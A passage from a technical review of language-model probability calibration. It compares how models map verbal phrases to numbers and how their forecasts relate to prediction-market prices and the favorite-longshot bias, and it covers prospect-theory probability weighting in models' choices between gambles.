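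Petridis and colleagues asked models what probability words mean, while Duan and colleagues chose the numbers for those words that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were correct. A model can read "very likely" as 85% and still be wrong most of the time when it uses the phrase. The result from Duan and colleagues is therefore evidence that GPT-4o is overconfident in its own answers. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would use "very likely" for an event with a 36% chance.

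The human averages differ too. "Possible" averages 46% in the table by Duan and colleagues and about 37% in the one that Petridis and colleagues used. The models' average of 51% is 5 points too high by the first standard and about 14 by the second.

### From a number to a word

Someone who uses a model to explain a risk needs it to turn a number into a word. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 estimates of the same probability, as a flood or cancer prediction system might produce. The estimates in each list clustered around a value between 5% and 95%. The models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

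GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time for a given value, and chose phrases for higher probabilities as the value rose. Its choices were off by an average of 8 percentage points from the middle of the range that experts assign to each phrase, with almost no bias in either direction (1 point). Seven of the other models, most of them small, had average errors between 24 and 41 points. Stating the central value in the prompt didn't help, so the models had trouble choosing the phrase rather than summarizing the estimates.

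All nine models overstated the likelihood on average. This seems to conflict with the findings of Petridis and colleagues, whose models would understate risks if they used phrases the way they interpret them. But one study's standard was expert ranges, and the other's was the readings of many different groups of people. The average also covers the whole scale from 5% to 95%, so overstatement in the middle could hide understatement near zero. The lowest value tested was 5%, so the experiment doesn't show which phrase a model would choose for 0.2%.

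Some small models may not have a stable mapping between words and numbers. Petridis and colleagues gave each model random numbers from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase to describe each one, and then asked in a new query what number the phrase stands for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which also took part in the risk communication study, were off by 27 and 28 points, more than the 25 points they would have been off by if they had always answered 50.

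Even a perfectly consistent model loses information if it uses few distinct numbers. With k evenly spaced values, the average error is at least 25/k percentage points. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers, so its average error is at least 2.8 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a probability near 50%, but it is larger than the difference between a 2% flood risk and a 0.2% one.

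## Forecasts of real events and the favorite-longshot bias

Researchers often judge a model's forecasts of real events against prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on elections, wars and football matches. These prices have their own errors, the best known of which is the favorite-longshot bias. A hedging model's errors would resemble this bias more than any other human pattern.

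### How the bias works

If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens and nothing otherwise, its price is the probability the market gives the event. The win rates in this table are invented to illustrate the bias.

| Price | Share of tickets that win | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 1% | −50% |
| 5 cents | 4% | −20% |
| 50 cents | 50% | 0% |
| 95 cents | 96% | +1.1% |
| 98 cents | 99% | +1.0% |

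The prices are too close to 50%, so they are underconfident as forecasts. The error is one percentage point at both ends, but the returns are very different because one cent is half of a 2-cent stake and only about 1% of a 98-cent stake.

Economists and psychologists first noticed the favorite-longshot bias at racetracks. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) traces it to a 1949 paper by Griffith. According to *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026), Ali (1977) compared bettors' odds with results in more than 20,000 horse races and found that the odds exaggerated low chances of winning and understated high ones. The paper also cites a 1988 review by Thaler and Ziemba, which describes a demand for unlikely bets with large payoffs at racetracks and in lotteries. Because racetracks keep a share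 of the money, bets on favorites and longshots both lose on average, but the bias means that bets on longshots lose more.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) distinguish two main explanations for the favorite-longshot bias. Bettors may knowingly pay 2 cents for a 1% chance of a dollar because they love risk. Or they may misperceive the odds and believe the chance is 2%. Both kinds of bettor pay the same price, so researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from returns on simple bets.

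Combined bets can, in principle, distinguish a love of risk from misjudged probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $1 only if two independent 10% longshots both win, which has a 1% chance. A risk lover who cares only about the final payoff and its probability would pay 2 cents, the same as for any other 1% ticket. A bettor who misreads each 10% as 12% and multiplies them would pay 1.44 cents.

Ottaviani and Sørensen offer a third explanation, in which the bias depends on the balance between private information and noise in the betting. This balance shifts as news arrives, so the bias could grow, shrink or change sign as an event approaches.

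Love of risk can't explain a favorite-longshot bias in a model that only outputs probabilities, because the model isn't placing bets. The model could still produce the bias by hedging, or by repeating market prices that already contain it.

### Polymarket in 2026

In the largest of the recent studies, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the bias on Polymarket, but its size and even its sign depend on how they averaged. They analyzed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026, comparing each purchase price with the ticket's eventual payout and ignoring fees and whether the buyer sold early.

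| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Every question | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Every event | +4.09% | positive |

An event here is a group of related questions, such as "Presidential Election Winner 2024", which had a separate question for each candidate. The average longshot return can change sign depending on whether every question or every event counts equally, because events with many questions tended to have worse longshot returns. Suppose one event has 30 questions at 5 cents, all of which lose, and 20 other events have one 5-cent question each, and two of those questions win. The average return is −20% if every question counts equally and about +90% if every event does.

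The 19% loss is also uncertain because a few events attracted much of the money, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The statistical evidence for the 6% loss is much stronger.

Even the larger loss reflects only a small error in probability. If 5-cent tickets lose 19.35%, they win about 4.0% of the time. If 95-cent tickets earn 0.83%, they win about 95.8% of the time. The errors are 0.23 and 0.18 in log-odds, so prices are about equally wrong at both ends, even though the percentage returns differ greatly in size.

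The pattern was consistent in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sports, where longshots made money whether each dollar or each question was given equal weight. The traders who had most often bought longshots in the past accounted for 26.6% of the next month's low-price purchases, but their returns were about the same as other longshot buyers'. Experienced accounts also lost money on longshots. These results are evidence against the idea that a small group of especially bad gamblers causes the bias, but they don't show whether buyers love risk or misjudge it.

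On weather questions, the bias changes over the two days before the outcome. Qiu and Qiu studied bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Between 30 and 48 hours before the daily peak, traders paid slightly too much for unlikely temperatures, by about 0.9 percentage points at 48 hours. By 3 to 9 hours before the peak, longshots were slightly too cheap and tickets costing 75 to 95 cents were much too expensive. At six hours, those tickets won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. This is the opposite of the favorite-longshot bias, in which favorites are too cheap.

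Qiu and Qiu describe the late error as nearly ten times the early one. The difference is smaller in log-odds. If a typical favorite cost 85 cents and a typical longshot 4 cents, the errors would be about 0.64 for the favorite and 0.26 for the longshot. Betting against the overpriced favorites in July 2026 would have returned 51% after fees, but on only 184 trades, with a confidence interval from 2% to 103%. Betting against the longshots returned −0.2% on 11,924 trades, so their early overpricing was too small to exploit.

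One analysis found that longshots were underpriced on Polymarket as a whole. The Stochastic Parrot's *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026), an automated analysis, covers 1,024 questions priced below 10% a week before they closed. Their average price was 1.12%, which implied that 11 or 12 would resolve "yes", but 25 did (2.44%). Selection may explain part of this gap, because the sample consists of heavily traded questions and a longshot that starts to come true in its last week attracts traders. The gap disappeared when the analysis used prices from 30 days before closing.

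Calibration varies similarly on Kalshi, a competing market. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* analyzes 292 million trades on the two platforms and attributes 87.3% of the variation in Kalshi's calibration to four factors: the time left, the subject, the interaction between them, and the size of the trade. No single correction would therefore turn a market price of 3% into the right probability.

### A million forecasts

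Prices can be well calibrated on average and still contain a substantial longshot bias. Dickerson and colleagues at Tel Aviv University (PNAS, 2026) studied about a million resolved questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events forecast at *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint with a nearly identical abstract, adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when little information was available.

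This result is consistent with the losses on Polymarket. If events priced at 5% happen 4% of the time, a buyer loses a fifth of the stake on average, and an insurer who relied on the price would overestimate expected claims by a quarter. The one-point gap is still barely visible on a chart from 0 to 100%.

Averaging across topics can hide larger errors. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Research from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the forecasts were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. The average error alone can't show whether hedging or a bias toward "yes" made the forecasts of conflict too high.

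*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) argues that calibration is a weak standard because it doesn't reward distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. But someone deciding whether to insure against a risk forecast at 2% still needs to know whether such risks occur about 2% of the time.

### Are models more cautious than markets?

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which each model receives news articles and current Kalshi prices, then gives a probability for every possible answer to a question. The paper compares the models' probabilities with market prices in a sample of 100 events and concludes that most models were more conservative than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to market prices.

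The comparison included only outcomes that happened, so it is a poor test of whether models overestimate rare events. Two hypothetical models see the market price and adjust its log-odds. One hedges by multiplying the log-odds by 0.8, and the other leans toward "no" by subtracting 0.59 from them.

| Market price | Hedging model | Model leaning to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% |
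| 95% | 91% | 91% |

A model that hedges and a model that leans toward "no" look equally cautious about events that the market considers nearly certain, but the first raises the probabilities of rare events while the second lowers them. Forecasts in the middle of the range can help distinguish the two. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market when prices were around 50% to 60%, which fits hedging better than a lean toward "no".

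Such a chart includes only events that happened, so its low end is nearly empty. If the prices are right, only 5 in 100 events priced at 5% happen, and the chart omits the other 95. The events that remain are also unrepresentative. If a model gave them 15%, the higher forecast may reflect hedging or something in the news that traders had missed.

A model can also be more cautious than the market and still be well calibrated. Suppose the market correctly prices 100 favorites at 98% and another 100 at 82%. A model that can't tell the two groups apart and gives every favorite 90% is perfectly calibrated, because 180 of the 200 win, but it is 8 points below the market on each of the near-certain events. The Prophet Arena models had the market prices, so this could explain their caution only if they partly ignored those prices.

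The market might also have been too extreme. Across all 1,367 events in the benchmark, the calibration error was 6.9 points for the market, 4.2 for GPT-5, 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0 for Llama 4 Scout. The models' less extreme forecasts may therefore have corrected some of the market's errors, though the averages don't show whether this happened at extreme probabilities. About three quarters of the events were in sports, where Polymarket doesn't show the usual bias either.

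The paper attributes the caution to the news articles. But the charts compare the models with the market rather than with the same models without the articles, so they don't isolate the effect of the news.

Prophet Arena's betting rule is to buy whichever side is cheaper relative to the model's forecast. If the market price implies a 5% chance and the model forecasts 8%, the rule is to buy "yes" at 5 cents. If the market price implies 95% and the model forecasts 92%, the rule is to buy "no", again at about 5 cents. A model that always hedged relative to the market, by forecasting closer to 50%, would therefore always bet on the longshot. Under this rule, GPT-5 got back 94 cents per dollar and Llama 4 Scout 81 cents. These losses alone aren't evidence of hedging, because they could have many causes, such as trading costs and bad forecasts.

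### Calibration without market prices

Tests that don't supply a market price show more of a model's own judgment. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, 12 models received news summaries and forecast 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Calibration was fairly good below 10%, as mentioned earlier, but the calibration plots showed that models asked directly for a probability were overconfident about events they considered likely. Qwen3-32B gave nearly 100% to events that happened about half of the time. GPT-4.1 was almost perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but its forecasts above that were much too high.

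The forecasts for likely events are too high, the opposite of what a favorite-longshot bias would produce. These errors could reflect overconfidence or a lean toward "yes", and the question set is probably too small to distinguish between the two at low probabilities.

The results were very different when the researcher instead asked the models to write a scene in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the answer on the day it became known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October 2024 update gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Accuracy also fell. For example, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

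The paper calls the two Claude models extremely underconfident, but their error at a stated 50% is a lean toward "no" rather than hedging toward 50%. Going from a stated 50% to a true 80% adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and the same shift would turn a stated 1% into a true 3.9%. If the models also leaned toward "no" at low probabilities, they would underestimate rare events, whereas a hedging model would overestimate them, but the example at 50% can't show whether they did.

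### Copying the market price

A model that sees a market price can get a good score by repeating it. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 250 questions from markets and forecasting sites in each round and puts a ten-day-old price or crowd forecast in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzes 423,396 resolved forecasts on such questions. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% earns 50 points.

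| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |

Without the price, these models did barely better than always forecasting 50%. When given the price, they improved by about 16 points but still did worse than they would have by repeating it. The price helped in 29 of 30 runs on identical questions. These results come from the benchmark's baseline runs, not from the best forecasting systems, which can search for information themselves.

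Many forecasts closely resemble market prices. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the price, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the ranking was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that resemblance doesn't prove copying. Two good forecasters can agree because they have the same information, and some systems may have looked up a newer price.

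A model that copies a market price also copies its errors. If traders price events that happen 4% of the time at 5 cents, the model will forecast 5%, and a test will show a favorite-longshot bias that came from the traders. When forecasting the day's highest temperature late on a hot afternoon, the model might instead copy traders' overconfidence.

Copying market prices can also hide a model's own errors. Suppose a model's forecast would be 10% without the market price, the market price is 2%, and 2% is correct. If the model averages the two in log-odds, with 80% of the weight on the market, its forecast is 2.8%. The test would then show an error of only 0.8 percentage points, although the same model would be 8 points too high on a similar question that has no market. Many risks that people ask models about, such as flooding at a particular house, have no market.

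There is also weak evidence of hedging in the ForecastBench data. About half of the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and the average forecaster does worst relative to the market on these questions. When the price is 2% and correct, a forecast of 0% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, while a forecast of 20% adds 0.032. Large losses on these questions must therefore come mainly from forecasts that are too far from whichever extreme the price is near. Some of those forecasts may be badly wrong rather than hedged, such as a forecast of 90% when the market price is 2%. A separate calibration curve for questions with a market price below 5%, using the runs without prices, would help distinguish the two.

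### Near parity with the best human forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared leading systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The top-ranked system, Cassi, scored slightly better than the superforecasters on market questions, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

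The comparison is narrow because the 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems may be combining market prices rather than forecasting independently. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

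Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price given in the prompt. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

The gap between professional forecasters and bots was also small in FutureEval, a separate contest. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 round, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. The spring 2026 round included 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

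The study of 464 Metaculus questions is weaker evidence of a large human lead than it first appeared. It reported a Brier score of 0.0225 for experts and 0.135 for o3, but the experts' figure seems to be a median across questions, while o3's is an average. The experts' average was 0.157, on a subset of 157 questions. An average so far above the median means that the experts did very well on most questions and very badly on a few, which is the kind of error that matters at extreme probabilities.

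Equal average scores don't show that models are as well calibrated as people at probabilities below 5%. Suppose half of all questions concern events with a 1% chance, and a model gives each of them 4%. This error would worsen its average Brier score by only 0.00045. The confidence interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market is about 75 times as wide, so average scores would not reveal a fourfold error on half the questions.

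The human comparison also contains very few upsets. At most about 28 of the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions were nearly certain according to the market. If each had a 2% chance of an upset, we would expect about 0.6 upsets, far too few to test calibration.

Superforecasters may not be well calibrated at the extremes either. Advisor Perspectives (2026) published a comparison in which events that superforecasters or Polymarket put below 20% almost never happened, and those they put above 80% almost always did. Such forecasters are hedging by keeping their probabilities too close to 50%, and a model trained or selected to match them could learn to do the same.

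### Whether models share the bias

A favorite-longshot pattern requires errors at both ends, with unlikely events rated too high and likely ones too low. None of these studies demonstrates both errors for the same model and prompt. For likely events, the closest evidence comes from Llama 4 Scout, which rated them too low when given news and market prices, but only in comparison with the market. Before its training on forecasting questions, GPT-OSS-120B probably rated many unlikely events too high, though the evidence doesn't extend to events below 1%. With direct prompts and no prices, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 rated likely events too high.

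Some models may therefore hedge about rare events, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that models in general have the bettors' bias. Moving every forecast away from 50% would help a model that hedges but make Qwen3-32B's forecasts of likely events even worse. The models tested were also released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models are more accurate on average, but they may still have the same calibration errors.

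## Choices between gambles and the probability weighting function

Someone who knows the exact chance of a flood can still act as if it were larger or smaller, for example by overpaying for insurance. Psychologists call this probability weighting, and it is different from misjudging the chance itself, as a model may do when it forecasts a flood. They measure it by offering people gambles with stated odds. Researchers have repeated these experiments on language models, but the results are only weak evidence about the probabilities that models state.

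### Wrong beliefs and wrong weights

Suppose a house has a 1% annual chance of a flood that would cause $68,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $680 a year. The table shows the most that four owners would pay for full insurance if each dollar matters equally to them.

| Chance the owner believes | Weight in the decision | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $680 |
| 5.5% | 5.5% | $3,740 |
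| 1% | 5.5% | $3,740 |
| 5.5% | 13.8% | $9,400 |

Two of the owners would pay $3,740, one because of a false belief and the other because of a distorted weight. The amount alone doesn't show which error an owner made. For the same reason, betting odds alone can't show whether bettors misjudge a horse's chances. Asking the owners how likely a flood is would show which of them has the false belief. The owner in the last row makes both errors, which compound.

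A language model can also estimate probabilities wrongly without giving them the wrong weight in its choices, and vice versa. Calibration tests measure errors in the estimates, while choices between gambles can reveal errors in the weights because the prompt supplies the probability and the model only has to use it.

### The weighting function

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight w(p) instead of by its probability p. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version uses the function

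w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. For a 1% chance, p^γ is 0.0603 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.9939. Their sum, 1.0541, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.090, so the weight is 0.0603/1.090, or about 5.5%. The table also includes two other values of γ, which are used below.

| Stated chance | γ = 0.61 | γ = 0.81 | γ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.37% | 0.03% |
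| 1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 19% | 14% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 42% | 48% | 49% |
| 90% | 71% | 84% | 92% |
| 99% | 91% | 97% | 99.4% |

When γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. Values below 1 overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and values slightly above 1 do the opposite.

A common alternative is Prelec's function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.65, it gives 1% a weight of 6.7%, close to the 5.5% above. But it gives 0.1% a weight of 3.0%, twice as much as Tversky and Kahneman's function. Two formulas that fit ordinary gambles about equally well can therefore give different weights to very rare outcomes.

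*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) explains the curve as the result of noise in how people represent even a stated probability. In models fitted to data from 75 people who priced lotteries, this representation is most precise near 0 and 1. On this account, part of the distortion arises when people take in the number, before they decide anything. This error differs from a bad forecast because people were given the correct probability.

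Prospect theory also has a value function. A gain of x dollars has the value x^σ, and a loss of x dollars has the value −λ·x^σ, where λ measures how much more losses hurt than gains please. Probability weights are hard to measure because choices depend on the value function too. If someone turns down a 50% chance of $100 for a sure $45, the reason could be a σ below 1 or a weight below 50%. An experiment has to vary both the amounts and the probabilities to separate the effects of σ and the weights.

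### Early tests on models

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted these functions to models that are now mainly of historical interest. They measured certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that a player values as much as a gamble. A player who cares only about expected value, the average payoff, has a certainty equivalent of $5 for a 10% chance of $50.

Seven of the nine models failed a basic consistency check, for example by rejecting a sure amount and then accepting a worse one. The two that passed, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, did not distort probabilities for gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small probabilities even more than people do. The prompts stated the expected value of each gamble, so a model could choose by comparing that figure with the sure amounts. The result for gains is therefore weak evidence that the models weighted the probabilities correctly.

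*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024 on 16 questions from psychology. One question offers a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $5, and then between a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. Most people take the gamble in the first case and the sure loss in the second. Overweighting the 0.1% chance explains both choices. If it gets a weight of 1.4%, the gamble feels like a gain or loss of about $72.

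None of the four main models gave this pair of answers even once in 100 attempts.

| Model | Rational pair | Human pair | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Bini and colleagues treated two cautious choices as the rational pair in a similar question. If they did so here, every answer in the last column was to accept a 0.1% risk of losing $5,000 to save $5. That would be hard to explain by the overweighting of small probabilities.

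The same models often behaved like people on other questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions, all except this one. A model can therefore share many human biases without sharing the human weighting of rare events. But this result comes from a single question. Asking it 100 times shows how stable each model's answer is, but doesn't test whether the pattern holds for other amounts and probabilities.

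Warning models about the biases made their answers less rational. Telling them to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the prospect theory questions by about 4 percentage points. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid such mistakes, then lowered it by 29 points.

### Reasoning models and expected value

Newer models, especially those trained to reason through math problems, mostly choose the option with the higher expected value. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 Americans. They used three pairs of gambles:

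- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair of gambles appeared as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three kinds of request for an explanation. Ge and colleagues compared the choices with those of an imaginary player who always maximizes expected value.

The models fell into two groups. Among the leading commercial models, the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the imaginary player's at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5. The conversational models also changed their choices when the order of the options or the wording changed, and the switch between gains and losses affected them more than it affected people.

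Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants' correlation with the imaginary player was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the split. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B was in the conversational group, while the version trained for math was in the reasoning group. Other pairs of open models showed the same pattern.

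Models' choices also closely follow expected value in other experiments. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it had a higher expected value than the sure option and 3% of the time when it had a lower one. The older GPT-4o-mini took it 83% and 54% of the time, respectively.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, followed the trend across generations of OpenAI models. In a game, the models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The average certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. A model that maximizes expected value and takes the sure option in a tie would switch between 9 and 10 tokens, which gives a certainty equivalent of 9.5.

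Claude Opus 5 was an exception to this trend. It was more cautious, and its certainty equivalent changed by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. This difference in presentation did not affect three other recent models.

We can't tell from these gambles how a model weights rare outcomes, because they all used a 50% chance. We also can't determine the weight a model gives to 50%, because GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.6 fits both a weight of 38% with σ = 1 and a correct weight of 50% with σ = 0.71. Mikaelson and colleagues left gambles with very small probabilities for later work.

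### When the wording decides

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, finds more human-like behavior and argues that models acquire the patterns of prospect theory from human language. He gave five models original scenarios with three options each, described as gains or as losses, and then repeated the problems with only the mathematics. He concludes that the models' choices depend heavily on the context that the words supply.

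This is compatible with the results for reasoning models. Payne's options had equal expected values, so maximizing expected value doesn't determine which one a model chooses, and wording can easily affect the choice. GPT-5.2 also chose less consistently when expected values were equal, taking the gamble 28% of the time.

Wording can strongly affect a model's choices. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), every model chose the safe option less often when the question described losses instead of gains. Without further information, the difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Access to four cards with more information cut the difference from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but raised it from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Inferring these models' beliefs from their choices could therefore give very different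 results for two descriptions of the same risk.

### Described and experienced risks

People tend to overweight a rare outcome when a description gives its odds, as prospect theory predicts, but to underweight it when they have to learn the odds by choosing repeatedly and seeing the results. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Small samples are one reason for the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds. Someone who has lived by a river for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having seen a flood with a 1% annual probability. They may ignore the risk because they underestimate the probability, even if they don't distort how they weight it. The gap therefore combines errors in belief with errors in weighting, which gambles with stated odds are designed to separate.

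Ge and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading models' choices moved away from expected value and became more like people's. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for conversational models. People's choices moved closer to expected value. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so they could probably handle the length of the list.

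When results are given in a list, the models see them all at once. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) instead had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people make 100 choices in a row and showed them what both options had paid after each choice. In two of the tasks, the safe option always paid 0 and the risky option had a rare outcome with a 10% chance. The ranges for the models cover two ways of showing them the history.

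| Risky option | Expected value | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, but −10 in one round out of ten | −0.1 | 71% | 74% to 90% |
| −1, but +10 in one round out of ten | +0.1 | 28% | 14% to 49% |

Both people and models mostly chose the option with the lower expected value, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. But the models made these choices differently, often by picking whichever option had done better in the previous round. Averaged over four tasks, this rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's.

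A player who always follows that rule would choose the risky option about 90% of the time in the first task and 10% in the second. This looks like strong underweighting, even though the player never weighs probabilities. The order of events shows the difference. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People reacted over a longer period and became more sensitive to the rare outcome again many rounds later.

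The two models are old and small by current standards, and the wrong choice lost only 0.1 points per round on average. The experiment still shows that a model can match people's average choices for entirely different reasons.

### Unstable weights

A fitted γ would be useful if it described a lasting property of a model. There are good reasons to doubt that it does.

The first problem is that if a model nearly always maximizes expected value, many combinations of γ and σ predict the same choices. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the fitted γ was 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model. Both fits were almost perfect, with correlations of 1.00 between predicted and actual choices. Yet the first value gives a 1% chance a weight of 2.4% and the second gives it 0.48%, as the earlier table shows. The smallest probability in the experiment was 10%, so the data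 can't be used to tell which is right.

The reported uncertainty also suggests that the γ estimates are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's γ runs from 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes the estimate itself, 0.81. For people, the interval runs from 0.01 to 2.21, and a slightly different version of the formula lowers the estimate from 0.79 to 0.13. Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact values.

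In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether prospect theory describes language models. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people, 256 times each. The theory fit two of the models too poorly to meet their criteria. Among the other five, γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.69 for people.

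Taken literally, these values give a 1% chance a weight of 6.3% for Mistral and about 1 in 20 million for Qwen. But a γ of 3.6 also gives a 50% chance a weight of only 13%, so the fit may reflect a general reluctance to gamble. The experiment also kept models from working out expected values by switching off their reasoning or forbidding the calculation, so its results describe quick answers and may not apply to reasoning models in normal use.

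Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "unlikely". To find the probability that a model treated as equivalent to each phrase, they offered it a choice between a prize with a chance described by the phrase and the same prize with a numerical chance, and looked for the number at which it chose each equally often. They used these values to pick phrases that kept the probabilities in the lotteries about the same. For most models, γ rose, and the parameter for losses also changed. This suggests that γ is not a stable feature of a model.

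A model's preference between two gambles can reverse when it is asked what each is worth instead of which it would choose. An 80% chance of $25 and a 20% chance of $100 both have an expected value of $20. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose the safer of two such gambles but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It compared choices and prices for 28 pairs of gambles, with a separate query for each answer. The choice and the prices disagreed 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% of the time at the highest.

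Some disagreement between choices and prices is unavoidable when two gambles are worth about the same, since a model that chose at random would pick the gamble it had priced lower half the time. But random errors should go in both directions about equally often. At the highest settings, models chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one 25% of the time, and did the reverse only 5% of the time.

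No weighting function w lets the simple form of prospect theory explain choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. The choice requires w(0.8)·v(25) to be larger than w(0.2)·v(100), where v is the value function, and the prices require the opposite. Fitting γ to the choices would therefore give a different result from fitting it to the prices.

### From gambles to stated probabilities

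A model that uses stated probabilities correctly when choosing between gambles can still misestimate the probability of a flood. When a prompt says that the chance is 1%, GPT-5.6 may well use exactly 1%. If it has to estimate the chance itself, it might say 4%, and its choices between gambles would not reveal that error. A model could also state a well-calibrated 1% and then recommend insurance as if the chance were 5.5%.

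Evidence about gambles can't settle whether models hedge in their forecasts. A γ below 1 and hedging both make small probabilities look larger, but γ is estimated from choices between gambles, not from forecasts. Adjusting a model's stated probabilities because of its choices could also make a correct forecast wrong. If the stated 1% is right, the adjustment would introduce an error and leave the faulty weighting in place.

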